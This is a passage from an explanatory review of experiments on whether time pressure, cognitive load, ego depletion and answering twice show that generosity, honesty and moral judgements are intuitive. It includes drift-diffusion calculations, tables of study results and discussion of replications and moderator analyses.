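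Response time is a poor guide to deliberation even on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) tested 391 people and found only a weak relationship between how long they took and whether they were right. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) used both decision time and the reflection test in an experiment with 652 people. Slower choices were somewhat less generous among people who habitually take the point of view of others, but scores on the test showed no comparable pattern. Two common measures of deliberation therefore gave different results for the same choices. The evidence supports little more than D'Ecclesiis and colleagues' view that decision time is an imperfect proxy for deliberation.

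### The drift-diffusion model

None of this directly undermines experiments with deadlines, as Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge. When researchers assign deadlines at random, the hurried group does not consist of those who found the choice easy. But people can behave differently under a deadline without switching from one kind of thinking to another. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first developed to explain memory and perception, shows how a single process can produce such a change.

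In the model, a person chooses between two options by accumulating noisy evidence. A running total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for the selfish option and one for the prosocial option. It moves in small steps, partly towards the option the person values more and partly at random. The person chooses the option whose boundary the total reaches first.

Let the selfish boundary be at 0 and the prosocial boundary at *a*, so that *a* is the distance between them. The starting point is *z*. The drift, *v*, is the average movement per unit of time, which is positive if the evidence favours the prosocial option and negative if it favours the selfish one. If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of a prosocial choice is

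(1 − exp(−2*vz*)) ÷ (1 − exp(−2*va*)).

The model explains why easy choices are quick. With *a* = 2 and a starting point halfway between the boundaries, a person who values both options equally takes 1 unit of time on average. With a drift of 2 in either direction, the average time falls to about 0.48.

Researchers usually represent time pressure by moving the boundaries closer together, so that a person settles for less evidence. Consider someone who starts 60 percent of the way to the prosocial boundary, but for whom the evidence favours the selfish option, with *v* = −0.5. Without a deadline, let *a* = 2, so *z* = 1.2. The chance of a prosocial choice is

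(1 − exp(1.2)) ÷ (1 − exp(2)) = (−2.32) ÷ (−6.39) = 0.36.

If a deadline halves *a* to 1, then *z* = 0.6 and the chance becomes

(1 − exp(0.6)) ÷ (1 − exp(1)) = (−0.82) ÷ (−1.72) = 0.48.

With the deadline, the decision takes about a quarter as long, and the share of prosocial choices rises from 36 to 48 percent. For a person with the opposite starting point and drift, the share falls from 64 to 52 percent. In the model, both people weigh evidence the same way with or without a deadline, and neither switches from one system of thinking to another. A researcher might still conclude that the deadline exposed one person's generous intuition and the other's selfish intuition.

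The table adds two more cases.

| Starting point | Drift | Prosocial choices, *a* = 2 | Prosocial choices, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the way to the prosocial boundary | −0.5 (selfish) | 36% | 48% |
| 60% of the way to the selfish boundary | +0.5 (prosocial) | 64% | 52% |
| Halfway | −0.5 (selfish) | 27% | 38% |
| 0.25 above halfway | +0.2 (prosocial) | 71% | 79% |

The person who starts halfway has no initial leaning, yet still becomes 11 points more prosocial under pressure, because random movement matters more when there is less evidence and pushes choices towards 50 percent. A rise in giving among mostly selfish people is therefore weak evidence that they have a generous first impulse. An unbiased start can't explain a change away from 50 percent, as in the last row, or a change that crosses 50 percent.

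### Does pressure strengthen existing leanings?

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, looked for such changes. They had 102 people make 200 choices about dividing money with another participant. In one choice, a person could take 95 points and give the other participant 18, or take 85 and give them 21. People had two seconds to make some choices, had to look at the options for ten seconds before making others, and made the rest at their own pace.

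People who were mostly selfish at their own pace became more selfish under time pressure (p = 0.041), and people who were mostly prosocial became more prosocial (p = 0.024). A forced delay made the selfish people less selfish, but its effect on the prosocial people was not significant. The model predicts the opposite pattern for people who start halfway between the two options. Chen and Krajbich propose that people start near the option they usually choose, so a deadline leaves them less time to move away from it.

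The researchers estimated each person's starting point from the choices made without a time limit. On average, people who became more selfish under pressure than under delay started 56 percent of the way to the selfish boundary, and those who became more prosocial started 55 percent of the way to the prosocial one. These biases are small, but adding a starting bias improved the model for 71 of the 102 people. The evidence is useful because the researchers estimated the bias from different choices than the ones they used it to explain.

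The prediction also assumes that the starting point stays the same distance from halfway when the boundaries move closer. In the last row of the table, it stays 0.25 above halfway, so it goes from 62.5 to 75 percent of the way to the prosocial boundary, and the leaning has more influence. If it had stayed at 62.5 percent of the way, the same deadline would have made this person less prosocial. Chen and Krajbich assumed a fixed distance in their simulations, but they could not check this by fitting the model to the hurried choices, because the time limit distorted the decision times.

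They also tested whether hurried people still compared the options. An automatic response should take about the same time whatever the payoffs are. Under the two-second limit, people still chose faster when they had a stronger preference, which suggests they were weighing the options. Forst and Glöckner reached a similar conclusion about hurried choices between stocks.

### What hurried people look at

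As Chen and Krajbich use it, the drift-diffusion model assumes that people take in both payoffs from the start. But people must read one number before the other, and someone in a hurry may never read the second. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, argue that this explains much of the effect of deadlines. They recorded people's eye movements as they chose between a proposed division of money and $50 for each side. Each proposal gave one side more than $50 and the other less.

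Participants tended to look at their own payoff for about the first 0.3 seconds when they had 1.5 seconds to choose, but showed no reliable preference when they had 10 seconds. The 60 participants made generous choices 37 percent of the time under the short limit and 41 percent under the long one, but this difference did not appear in two further samples. Looking early at one's own payoff was associated with less generosity, especially under the short limit.

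Teoh and colleagues built a version of the drift-diffusion model in which a payoff counts only once a person has looked at it, and counts for more while they are looking. Across 50 people, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of time pressure on each person's generosity was 0.48 for this model and 0.22 for Chen and Krajbich's. The new model predicted clearly better, though it had the advantage of using each person's recorded eye movements. Contrary to what Chen and Krajbich found, people who were generous with plenty of time did not become more generous under pressure.

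Selfish people may look at their own payoff first, so eye movements alone can't show that looking changes choices. Teoh and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which 200 people had to click to reveal each amount. In some rounds the software set which amount they saw first, so their existing preferences couldn't determine the order. Under time pressure, seeing their own payoff first cut the odds of a generous choice by more than half. With more time, the order made no clear difference.

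In a 2022 study, members of the same team compared a dictator game with a version of the ultimatum game, in which the partner could veto the choice and leave both with nothing. In the dictator game, time pressure made people attend more to their own payoff and choose more selfishly. In the ultimatum game, where a selfish choice could provoke a veto, time pressure made people attend more to the partner's payoff and choose more generously.

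*Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson, 2025) reports a later preregistered experiment by the same team with 200 people, half in each game. Participants could see an amount only while they held the cursor over it, so the researchers could tell which amounts each person had seen before choosing.

| Game and time limit | Amounts viewed per choice | Choices made without seeing both amounts |
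|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 10 seconds | 2.17 | 6% |
| Dictator game, 1.5 seconds | 1.39 | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, 10 seconds | 2.21 | 3% |
| Ultimatum game, 1.5 seconds | 1.66 | 33% |

In the dictator game, people made most hurried choices without knowing how much one of the two players would get. Such a choice can look selfish even if the person would have been generous after seeing the other amount. People in the ultimatum game looked at their partner's payoff first more often than people in the dictator game, and time pressure widened this gap. Once Teoh and colleagues accounted for what people had looked at, neither the game nor people's general concern for others helped explain how time pressure changed their choices.

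One important difference from the 2022 results was that time pressure made people more selfish in both games, though the effect was smaller in the ultimatum game. The researchers excluded 239 of the 439 people recruited, 51 of them for making more than half their choices in one of the time conditions without looking at either amount. The exclusions were planned, but they removed some of the people who had coped worst with the task, so the sample probably understates how often hurried people choose without looking at the amounts.

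It is harder to say how much this explains about the public goods experiments, where people make a single choice and have no new payoffs to look up. Teoh and colleagues' participants made over a hundred choices, each with new amounts to read in 1.5 seconds. The closest parallel in the earlier evidence is Konrad and colleagues' Munich experiment on lying, in which many hurried people had not noticed that they could lie.

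### Mistakes that look like generosity

A deadline can also cause people to misjudge which choice is best. In the standard public goods game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, so a selfish player's mistake can only raise the contribution. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, raised the possibility that time pressure confuses players and that researchers then mistake this confusion for intuitive cooperation.

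Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed two games in which some mistakes are easy to recognise. Each of four players had $10 to contribute or keep. A player earned the most by contributing $3 in one game and $7 in the other, while the group did best if everyone contributed $9. Contributing less than $3 in the first game or $7 in the second left both the player and the rest of the group worse off, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had any reason to do it.

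In the first experiment, 160 students chose at their own pace. The researchers then ran another experiment with slightly different payoffs, in which 80 students had to answer within 35 seconds and 80 others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Their average contributions were as follows.

| Group | Game where $3 pays best | Game where $7 pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Own pace, faster half | $5.54 | $6.08 |
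| Own pace, slower half | $4.56 | $7.05 |
| Time pressure | $5.85 | $5.55 |
| Forced delay | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Students who decided slowly or were made to wait gave far more when giving $7 paid best than when giving $3 did, while those who decided quickly or were hurried gave about the same in both games. A researcher who ran only the $3 game at people's own pace might therefore conclude that generosity is intuitive, and one who ran only the $7 game might conclude the opposite. In the first experiment, 73 percent of the contributions that hurt everyone came from the faster half of students. In the second, 68 percent of the mistakes came from students under time pressure, so the deadline seems to have caused errors.

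The effect of practice supports this interpretation. When students played 10 more rounds without a time limit, average contributions fell towards $3 in one game and rose towards $7 in the other. Growing selfishness could explain the fall but not the rise. In the $7 games, clear mistakes dropped from 49 to 16 percent of choices.

These games were unusually hard, since students had to find the best choice in a large table of payoffs. The "fast" half took up to 41 seconds, longer than most people take over the standard game. Recalde and colleagues also ran a simpler game with a bonus for contributing, so that giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Fast deciders again gave less than slow ones. Krajbich and colleagues, by contrast, analysed only students who had passed a test of understanding. In their experiment, the faster half responded more to the payoffs than the slower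 half, raising their contributions from 14 to 70 percent as giving became cheaper. Speed seems to indicate confidence among people who understand a game, and a failure to work it out among people who don't.

Mistakes can make a group look more or less generous. If people who misunderstand choose at random, they give half their money on average. Suppose a deadline causes one person in ten to do this. A group that would otherwise give 40 percent will then give 41, but a group that would otherwise give 61 percent, as the people who waited did in the 21-laboratory replication, will give about 60. Such mistakes could hide a small cooperative effect of time pressure in that replication. They can't explain why 63 percent of hurried people cooperated in the experiment by Everett and colleagues, because random choices would have kept cooperation near 50 percent.

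### What a dual-process theorist can answer

Defenders of dual-process theory can accept most of the criticism of decision times without giving up the theory. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) reply to Krajbich and colleagues that the criticism applies only to theories that label one answer intuitive and the other deliberate. Evans and Stanovich had already criticised that practice.

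Pennycook and colleagues also argue that conflict between two answers may trigger deliberation. They cite puzzles in which people judge whether Paul is a nurse or a doctor. His description sounds like a doctor's, but he comes from a group made up almost entirely of nurses. People who went with the stereotype took about five seconds longer when the group's makeup contradicted it than when the two agreed. In this view, people notice the conflict and then think harder. An accumulation model also predicts slower answers when the evidence conflicts, so the delay alone doesn't favour either theory.

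The simplest accumulation models have more trouble explaining another result. When researchers made the numbers less lopsided, people who gave the stereotyped answer took less extra time, but people who went with the numbers took as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues think the second group needed the time to override the stereotype, which was equally strong in both versions. This evidence comes from probability puzzles, though, and nobody has shown the same pattern in choices about giving.

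Evans and Rand accept that decision times reflect conflict when people set their own pace. They argue that an imposed deadline still reveals intuition, because it changes how people think, however conflicted they are. But a deadline can also cause errors and make people miss information, and randomly assigning people to one doesn't remove either problem.

Evans and Rand cite a large analysis in which time pressure raised cooperation only among people who understood that they would earn the most by keeping the money. That increase is hard to explain as errors made by confused people. But in the 21-laboratory replication, among people who understood the payoffs, those who were hurried gave slightly less than those made to wait, so the pattern is not reliable.

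A dual-process theorist can also argue that the starting point in Chen and Krajbich's model is what they call intuition. Chen and Krajbich partly agree, since they offer the model as a way to reconcile the two approaches. A starting point built up from past choices would work much like the habits in the social heuristics hypothesis. The accounts differ over what happens next. If intuition is a separate process that ignores the details of the situation, as Evans and Rand describe it, hurried people should respond less to changes in the payoffs. Recalde and colleagues found this, but attributed it to mistakes. A habit of giving about half would produce much the same behaviour in their games. Researchers could separate the two explanations by explaining the payoffs to hurried players and then letting them revise their choices, since people should be readier to correct a mistake than to abandon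 a habit they endorse.

Teoh and colleagues say that their findings about attention don't rule out intuition, because looking first at one's own payoff could itself be automatic. In their experiments each amount always appeared in the same place, so people may have learned to look there without deciding to. To test this, they suggest moving the amounts predictably from one trial to the next. If people in a hurry kept looking at the old location, habit would be guiding their attention, and if they looked straight at the new one, they would be choosing what to find out.

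## Have other ways of limiting deliberation given firmer results?

Telling people to follow their emotions is the only alternative to time pressure that has had a clear and repeatable effect on generosity or honesty. Cognitive load, a second task that occupies working memory, reduces deliberation only a little. Ego depletion, the supposed tiring of self-control, may hardly exist. The two-response method, in which people choose once in a hurry and again with time to think, has been more informative. Its results suggest that, whether people end up choosing selfishly or generously, most made the same kind of choice at first.

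### Which techniques change how people think?

If a technique has no effect on generosity, deliberation may not matter for generosity, or the technique may not have changed how much people deliberated. To check the techniques themselves, Isler and Yilmaz tried them on questions with right answers. They randomly assigned 3,667 British residents to 18 conditions, with about 200 people in each. Everyone answered five questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Three came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Another asked whether roses must be living things if all living things need water and roses need water. (They are living things, but it doesn't follow.)

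The table shows the average number of right answers. The last column gives the difference from the control groups in standard deviations.

| Technique | Right answers out of 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.2 | – |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | 1.4 | −0.53 |
| 5-second deadline | 1.5 | −0.46 |
| 10-second deadline | 1.6 | −0.38 |
| Remembering five dots in a 4 × 4 grid | 1.9 | −0.23 |
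| Remembering four dots in a 3 × 3 grid | 1.9 | −0.19 |
| Writing about a time when intuition worked | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 10-second delay | 2.2 | −0.01 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.3 | +0.01 |
| 20-second delay | 2.3 | +0.02 |
| Writing about a time when reasoning worked | 2.3 | +0.06 |
| Payment for right answers | 2.5 | +0.18 |
| Explaining each answer in writing | 2.5 | +0.19 |
| Short training | 2.7 | +0.31 |
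| Long training | 3.2 | +0.58 |

All five differences between −0.05 and +0.06 could be due to chance. Forcing people to wait therefore did not make them reason better, which suggests that the deadline usually causes any difference between hurried and delayed people. The writing tasks also failed, and nearly a third of the people who started them gave up. Rand, Greene and Nowak used such tasks in two of their 2012 experiments, and a larger repeat of one of those experiments found no significant effect. If the tasks don't change how people think, neither the original results nor the failed repeat can show whether cooperation is intuitive.

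Long training worked best. Participants answered three trick questions, read explanations of common mistakes, and summarised what they had learned. But the test used similar questions, so the training may have taught people to spot trick questions without making them more reflective about money or other people. Isler and Yilmaz recommend repeating the cooperation experiments with training in place of a delay.

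The deadlines worked partly by causing mistakes other than the intuitive ones. On the three reflection questions, people could choose a tempting wrong answer or one that was not tempting. About 20 percent of the control groups chose at least one wrong answer that was not tempting, compared with 35 percent of people with a five-second deadline and about 20 percent of people under cognitive load from a memory task. Cognitive load therefore limits deliberation with fewer of these mistakes than a deadline, but it is only about half as strong.

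Isler and Yilmaz also found that people are poor judges of whether a technique has worked on them. People told to rely on reason reported much more reflection than the control groups but scored no better. People given a memory task scored worse but reported no less reflection. Many experiments on social choice check their methods by asking participants how they decided, which can wrongly suggest that a method worked.

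### Cognitive load and giving

Cognitive load limits deliberation only weakly, so detecting its effect on giving takes a large experiment. If load changed giving by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as it changed scores on the reasoning questions, a study would need roughly 780 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The main studies had between 136 and 430 participants.

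*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies that gave people a second mental task while they made decisions. Schulz and colleagues (2014) had 136 people choose between an equal and an unequal split of money with a passive recipient. Those who also had to spot repeated items in a sequence while choosing picked the equal split more often. Hauge and colleagues (2016) reported a series of dictator games with 348 people, some of whom had to remember a seven-digit number, and found no effect on giving.

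The two results need not conflict. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, people could recognise an equal split at a glance, but to judge an unequal one they had to weigh what each side would gain. Cognitive load may have made the simpler option more attractive without making anyone kinder. The difference could also be due to chance, since a study of 136 people can reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more.

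In a study of 405 people, Kessler and Meier found that cognitive load reduced donations to charity when the donation task came early in the session and increased them when it came later. An effect that reverses with the order of the tasks is hard to attribute to a generous or selfish intuition.

Tinghög and colleagues tested 311 Swedish students, who made four choices between keeping about $6 and giving it to a charity such as UNICEF. Before choosing, all of them watched a seven-minute silent video of an interview. One group also had to ignore words that appeared on the screen. In later sessions, the researchers increased the difference between the groups by having this group remember seven-digit numbers while choosing and the other group remember simple ones such as 112.

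People under load gave the money away in 61.5 percent of their choices, compared with 63.1 percent in the control group. The difference has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so this experiment alone can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But the result is consistent with the meta-analysis by Fromell and colleagues, in which the average effect of load on giving was close to zero.

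Cognitive load and time pressure have had similar effects on punishment. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people played a prisoner's dilemma and could then punish their partner. Under time pressure, players who had cooperated were less likely to punish a partner who had defected, as Mieth and colleagues had earlier found under cognitive load. But time pressure also made people more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game, so they seem to have been less careful about whom they punished rather than simply more lenient.

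### Load, deadlines and moral dilemmas

Psychologists have also used these methods to study judgements about sacrificing one person to save several. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Joshua Greene, who later worked on the 2012 cooperation experiments, proposed that an automatic emotional response leads people to reject the push. In his theory, people have to deliberate to reach the utilitarian judgement that the push is acceptable because it saves more lives.

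The theory predicts that cognitive load will make utilitarian judgements rarer and slower. Greene, Morelli and colleagues tested this with 82 people in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008). According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of numerals and responding whenever a 5 appeared. Load slowed utilitarian judgements by about 0.75 seconds but did not make them rarer, and it did not slow other judgements.

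Greene and colleagues considered this slowing direct evidence that utilitarian judgement depends on controlled thinking. Random assignment makes it better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow deciders. But load might slow any difficult or unusual choice, and approving of a killing is usually both. Load also did not lead people to make fewer utilitarian judgements, which was the more direct prediction.

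Tinghög and colleagues gave four dilemmas to the 311 students in their load experiment and to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States who had to answer either before a deadline or after a wait. In the switch dilemma, people could divert the trolley so that it killed one workman instead of five. In the fumes dilemma, they could divert deadly gas from three hospital patients to one. In the lifeboat dilemma, they could throw an injured person overboard to save everyone else. The table shows the percentage who approved of each action.

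| Dilemma | Time pressure | Forced delay | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, original version | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, revised version | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| Average of each person's judgements | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Time pressure raised average approval by 3.3 points (margin of error about 4), and cognitive load lowered it by 4.7 points (margin about 6). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the first result suggests that if time pressure does lower approval, as Greene's theory predicts, the effect is probably small. Time pressure significantly increased approval in the footbridge dilemma, for which the theory makes its strongest prediction.

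Careless answers can't explain the whole pattern. If hurried people had answered at random more often, approval would have moved towards 50 percent in every dilemma. It did in the footbridge dilemma, but in the switch dilemma it rose from 59 to 66 percent.

A supporter of the theory could object that the time limit was too long, since people had 35 seconds to read and judge each dilemma. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure led to more intuitive errors on a puzzle about the odds of drawing a coloured jellybean. But people had only seven seconds for that puzzle, so the check doesn't show that 35 seconds was short enough.

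*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies of such dilemmas, with 14,003 participants. On average, people pushed towards deliberation made slightly more utilitarian judgements, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). This may be an overestimate, because small studies with results against the theory seemed to be missing from the published literature. A standard correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02. The effect was no clearer in dilemmas like the footbridge, which involve direct physical harm.

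One result favours the theory. In studies whose checks indicated that their method had worked, the average effect was 0.11 and just significant. However, the most common check was a comparison of decision times, and deciding faster does not show that people reasoned less well.

In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) had 102 students decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five while remembering either a complicated or a simple pattern of dots. When saving the five required them to act, students made more utilitarian choices while remembering the complicated pattern, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. The pattern's complexity made no difference when they only had to let a friend act.

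Zheng and colleagues suggest that people can have two intuitions at once, one for saving more lives and one against doing harm. The experiments in *Dual processes and moral conflict* support this idea. People were less confident in dilemmas where the two conflicted, even when a demanding memory task limited their deliberation, so they seem to have noticed the conflict without much thought. But the new finding about utilitarian choices comes from a small sample, and the larger body of studies shows no consistent effect of cognitive load.

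Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, make a more basic objection. When a participant chooses to sacrifice one person, researchers usually infer that the participant reasoned about consequences. That inference is safe only if people never choose at random, make mistakes or reach the same choice in another way. If half of a group approves of the sacrifice, half may have reasoned about consequences, or everyone may have guessed. For the same reason, it is risky to infer that someone who chose selfishly in a money game had calculated.

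### Ego depletion

Two large collaborations directly tested the assumption behind ego-depletion experiments, that a tiring task leaves people with less self-control for what follows.

In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a preregistered test by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. Some participants responded to words containing the letter *e* but held back when the letter was next to or near another vowel, while others did an easier version. Everyone then took another test of self-control. The harder task reduced performance on this second test by only 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

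Defenders of ego depletion objected that the letter task was a poor way to tire people. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, then led a preregistered test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The estimated effect was 0.06 and not significant. The data were about four times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had the modest effect the researchers had specified. When the researchers added back the participants they had excluded under their rules, the effect was 0.08 and significant. Depletion may exist, but a study would need about 8,700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

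These tests greatly weaken the evidence on cheating. Depletion was the most common method in the first meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues. In two of the experiments by Pitesa and colleagues, it increased lies to abstract victims by more than half a standard deviation. A tiring task is unlikely to change honesty ten times as much as self-control, the ability it is supposed to weaken. Chance and selective publication are more likely explanations for the large effects. Some tiring tasks may also annoy people or make them feel they deserve more money, which could increase cheating without reducing self-control.

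Depletion has had almost no average effect on contributions in cooperation experiments. If the tiring tasks barely reduced people's self-control, this result does not count against the social heuristics hypothesis or the self-control account, because the experiments did not test either theory. Removing them from the evidence does not change the strength of the case for intuitive cooperation.

In Rehren's analysis of moral dilemmas, depletion had a larger effect than cognitive load or induction. Many of the depletion experiments used lack of sleep, stress or hard exercise instead of a short mental task, so the multi-laboratory tests don't apply to them directly. Sleep loss and stress also change mood, attention and arousal, and an effect on moral judgement could come from any of these.

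Researchers still use depletion tasks. Zha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, reported that a task meant to deplete self-control reduced helpfulness in an experiment with 221 children aged four to six. The large tests studied adults, and young children may tire more easily, so the result could be right. But it needs an independent replication before it can support a theory about deliberation.

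Their companion experiment with 153 children had a different problem. An adult pretended to spill a box of crayons by accident, and the researchers scored each child 1 for helping straight away, 0.5 for helping after a hint and 0 for not helping. Hurried children averaged 0.45 and the others 0.70. But Zha and colleagues had hurried the children by telling them that their ride was leaving in 10 seconds. A child who believed this had a good reason not to stay and help, even after thinking carefully.

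### Answering twice

The methods described so far compare different groups of people, so they can show only whether the average choice changes. With the two-response method, researchers can see what each person chooses before and after having time to deliberate.

De Neys and Raoelison (2025) used a typical procedure in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* to study how people rate other people's reasoning. Participants saw a pattern of crosses in a grid for two seconds and had to remember it. They then read a short description and had six seconds to give a rating. Next, they picked out the pattern from four options, reread the description and gave a final rating with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task together leave less room for deliberation than either would alone.

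The method also avoids the selection problem in the deadline experiments. If researchers exclude someone who answers too late, they lose both of that person's answers, so the hurried and unhurried choices still come from the same people. But the exclusions can make the sample less typical. When De Neys and Raoelison shortened the deadline to 5.5 seconds and made the pattern harder, they excluded 43 of 240 participants, compared with 5 of 240 before.

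Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) ran seven studies with economic games, reported in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices*. Participants chose between a selfish and a prosocial option under a deadline and a memory load, then chose again without either constraint. Both selfish and prosocial final choices usually matched the first ones.

Some theories hold that everyone has the same first impulse and that deliberation corrects it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people end up sharing their money and 40 keep it. If everyone's first impulse is to cooperate, the 40 should have started by sharing and then changed their minds. If everyone's first impulse is selfish, the 60 should have started by keeping the money. Bago and colleagues found that neither change was common, which is a problem for any such theory. They concluded that selfish and prosocial people differ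 mainly in their intuitions, not in whether they deliberate.

The finding is less damaging to milder versions of the theories. The social heuristics hypothesis allows for people who have learned from experience to be selfish, and its supporters now claim an average effect of only a few percentage points. An effect that small requires only a few people to change their minds, as long as more change in one direction than the other. But a theory of this kind would explain only those few people's decisions, not why most generous people are generous.

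The main objection is that the first answer may anchor the second. Someone who has just chosen to share may stick to that choice to appear consistent, or because they see no reason to rethink a question they have already answered. They might have chosen differently if they had deliberated from the start.

Isler and Yilmaz's experiment offers some evidence that a hurried first answer doesn't hold people back much when they reconsider. Two of its conditions used the two-response method. In the standard version, people first answered the reasoning questions under a five-second deadline and averaged 1.6 right answers out of 5. They then had to reconsider each question for at least 10 seconds, with their earlier answer still on the screen. Their final average was 2.1, close to the 2.2 of people who had answered only once.

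The other version gives some reason for doubt. People who gave a hurried first answer and then had to explain their final one averaged 2.2, while people who gave only one answer and explained it averaged 2.5. The 0.3 gap is about as large as its margin of error, and Isler and Yilmaz did not set out to compare these two groups, but anchoring would produce such a gap.

Anchoring is harder to rule out in social choices than on reasoning questions. Hurried answers to the reasoning questions are worse on average, so anchoring would lower the final scores. In most economic games, hurried and unhurried people are about equally generous on average, so even if everyone stuck to a hurried choice, the final choices would look much like those of people who chose only once. People also have an obvious reason to correct a reasoning mistake, but may be embarrassed to take money back after being generous.

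Still, people sometimes reverse a social choice. In Konrad and colleagues' Munich experiment, more than a third of the people who had been honest under time pressure lied when they could revise their reports, and many of them had only just noticed that they could lie. Anchoring therefore doesn't always stop people from changing their minds when they discover something new. In a simple game where both options are clear from the start, there may be little left to discover, which would explain why so few participants switched in the studies by Bago and colleagues.

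## Could opposite effects in different people be cancelling out?

Time pressure could make some people more cooperative and others more selfish, leaving the average almost unchanged. Nobody has ruled this out, but researchers have proposed several ways of telling the two groups apart, and most have failed in new data. The most promising is people's general concern for others, although much of the evidence for it is correlational.

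### What opposite effects would look like

Suppose a deadline raises contributions by 10 percentage points among a share *q* of people and lowers them by 10 points among everyone else. The average effect is then

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 10(2*q* − 1).

This average is zero if the two groups are equally large, so an average near zero can't show that a deadline affects nobody. But the average changes with the mix of people. It is +2 points if *q* is 60 percent and −2 points if *q* is 40 percent. Results from experiments with different kinds of participants should therefore differ by more than chance if opposite effects are cancelling out, but only by chance if the deadline has no effect.

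Results in the 21-laboratory replication varied hardly more than chance would produce. The I² of 2.72 percent implies that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1 point across laboratories. In the example above, the share *q* would have a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, which would be a remarkably stable mix across 12 countries. However, an estimate of I² from 21 laboratories is imprecise, so the mix could have varied somewhat more.

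Opposite effects could also change how widely contributions spread within the hurried group. The variance of the hurried group's contributions equals

variance without the deadline + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance measures whether people who would give more anyway are also the ones whom the deadline makes more generous. Suppose half of a group would give 80 percent of their money and half 40 percent, and a deadline moves them to 90 and 30. The average stays at 60, but the gap between the halves grows from 40 points to 60. If the effects are unrelated to how much people would give anyway, the change is much harder to see. With a standard deviation of 40 points, effects of plus and minus 10 increase it only to √(1,600 + 100), or 41.2.

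The experiments by Isler and colleagues allow a more direct check. After contributing up to 10 tokens, participants guessed what the others in their group had given. They later said, with no time limit, how much they would give in response to different contributions by the others. Together, these answers predict each person's contribution. If a deadline pushes people away from their considered preferences in either direction, the predictions should be less accurate for hurried people. In both experiments, 57 percent of participants contributed within one token of the prediction, and the time limits had no detectable effect on accuracy. The check is imperfect because people stated their preferences after choosing and may have matched them to what they had just done.

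### Why a moderator needs fresh data

A moderator is a characteristic of people or situations that changes the size or direction of an effect. To look for one, researchers compare the effect of time pressure in two groups, such as trusting and distrustful people. This takes far more participants than measuring the average effect. If the groups are equally large and contributions have a standard deviation of 40 points, the number needed for an 80 percent chance of success is

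*N* = (448 ÷ difference between the two effects)².

If a deadline raises contributions by 5 points in one group and lowers them by 5 in the other, the two effects differ by 10 points, and the study needs about 2,000 people to detect that difference. That assumes the researchers know who belongs to which group. If their questionnaire puts only three-quarters of people in the right group, the measured difference falls to 5 points and the study needs about 8,000 people.

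Smaller studies can still produce significant moderators by chance. If a deadline affects nobody and researchers try 20 independent moderators, the chance that at least one will reach significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Researchers can't confirm a moderator with the same data that suggested it, because they picked it for fitting those data. For example, researchers claimed that haste makes women more generous, but the pattern disappeared in 32 later experiments.

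Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025), in *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, tested many proposed moderators at once. They had 1,390 people, a representative sample of Norwegians, play a dictator game, some of them under time pressure. The *Journal of Economic Psychology* published the work in 2026 as *Intuitive prosociality: Heterogeneous treatment effects or false positive?*

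Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik estimated the effect of time pressure separately for groups defined by the proposed moderators, and analysed these estimates as if they came from separate studies. If time pressure has no effect in any group, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5 percent below 0.05. If it has real effects in opposite directions, small p-values should be more common than that, even when the average effect is zero. In the Norwegian data, the p-values were compatible with an even spread, about 5 percent of the tests were significant, and the effects varied negligibly between groups. The researchers concluded that earlier links between intuition and prosocial behaviour were probably false positives. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Intuitive Prosociality* (Strømland and Torsvik, 2019), drew much the same conclusion.

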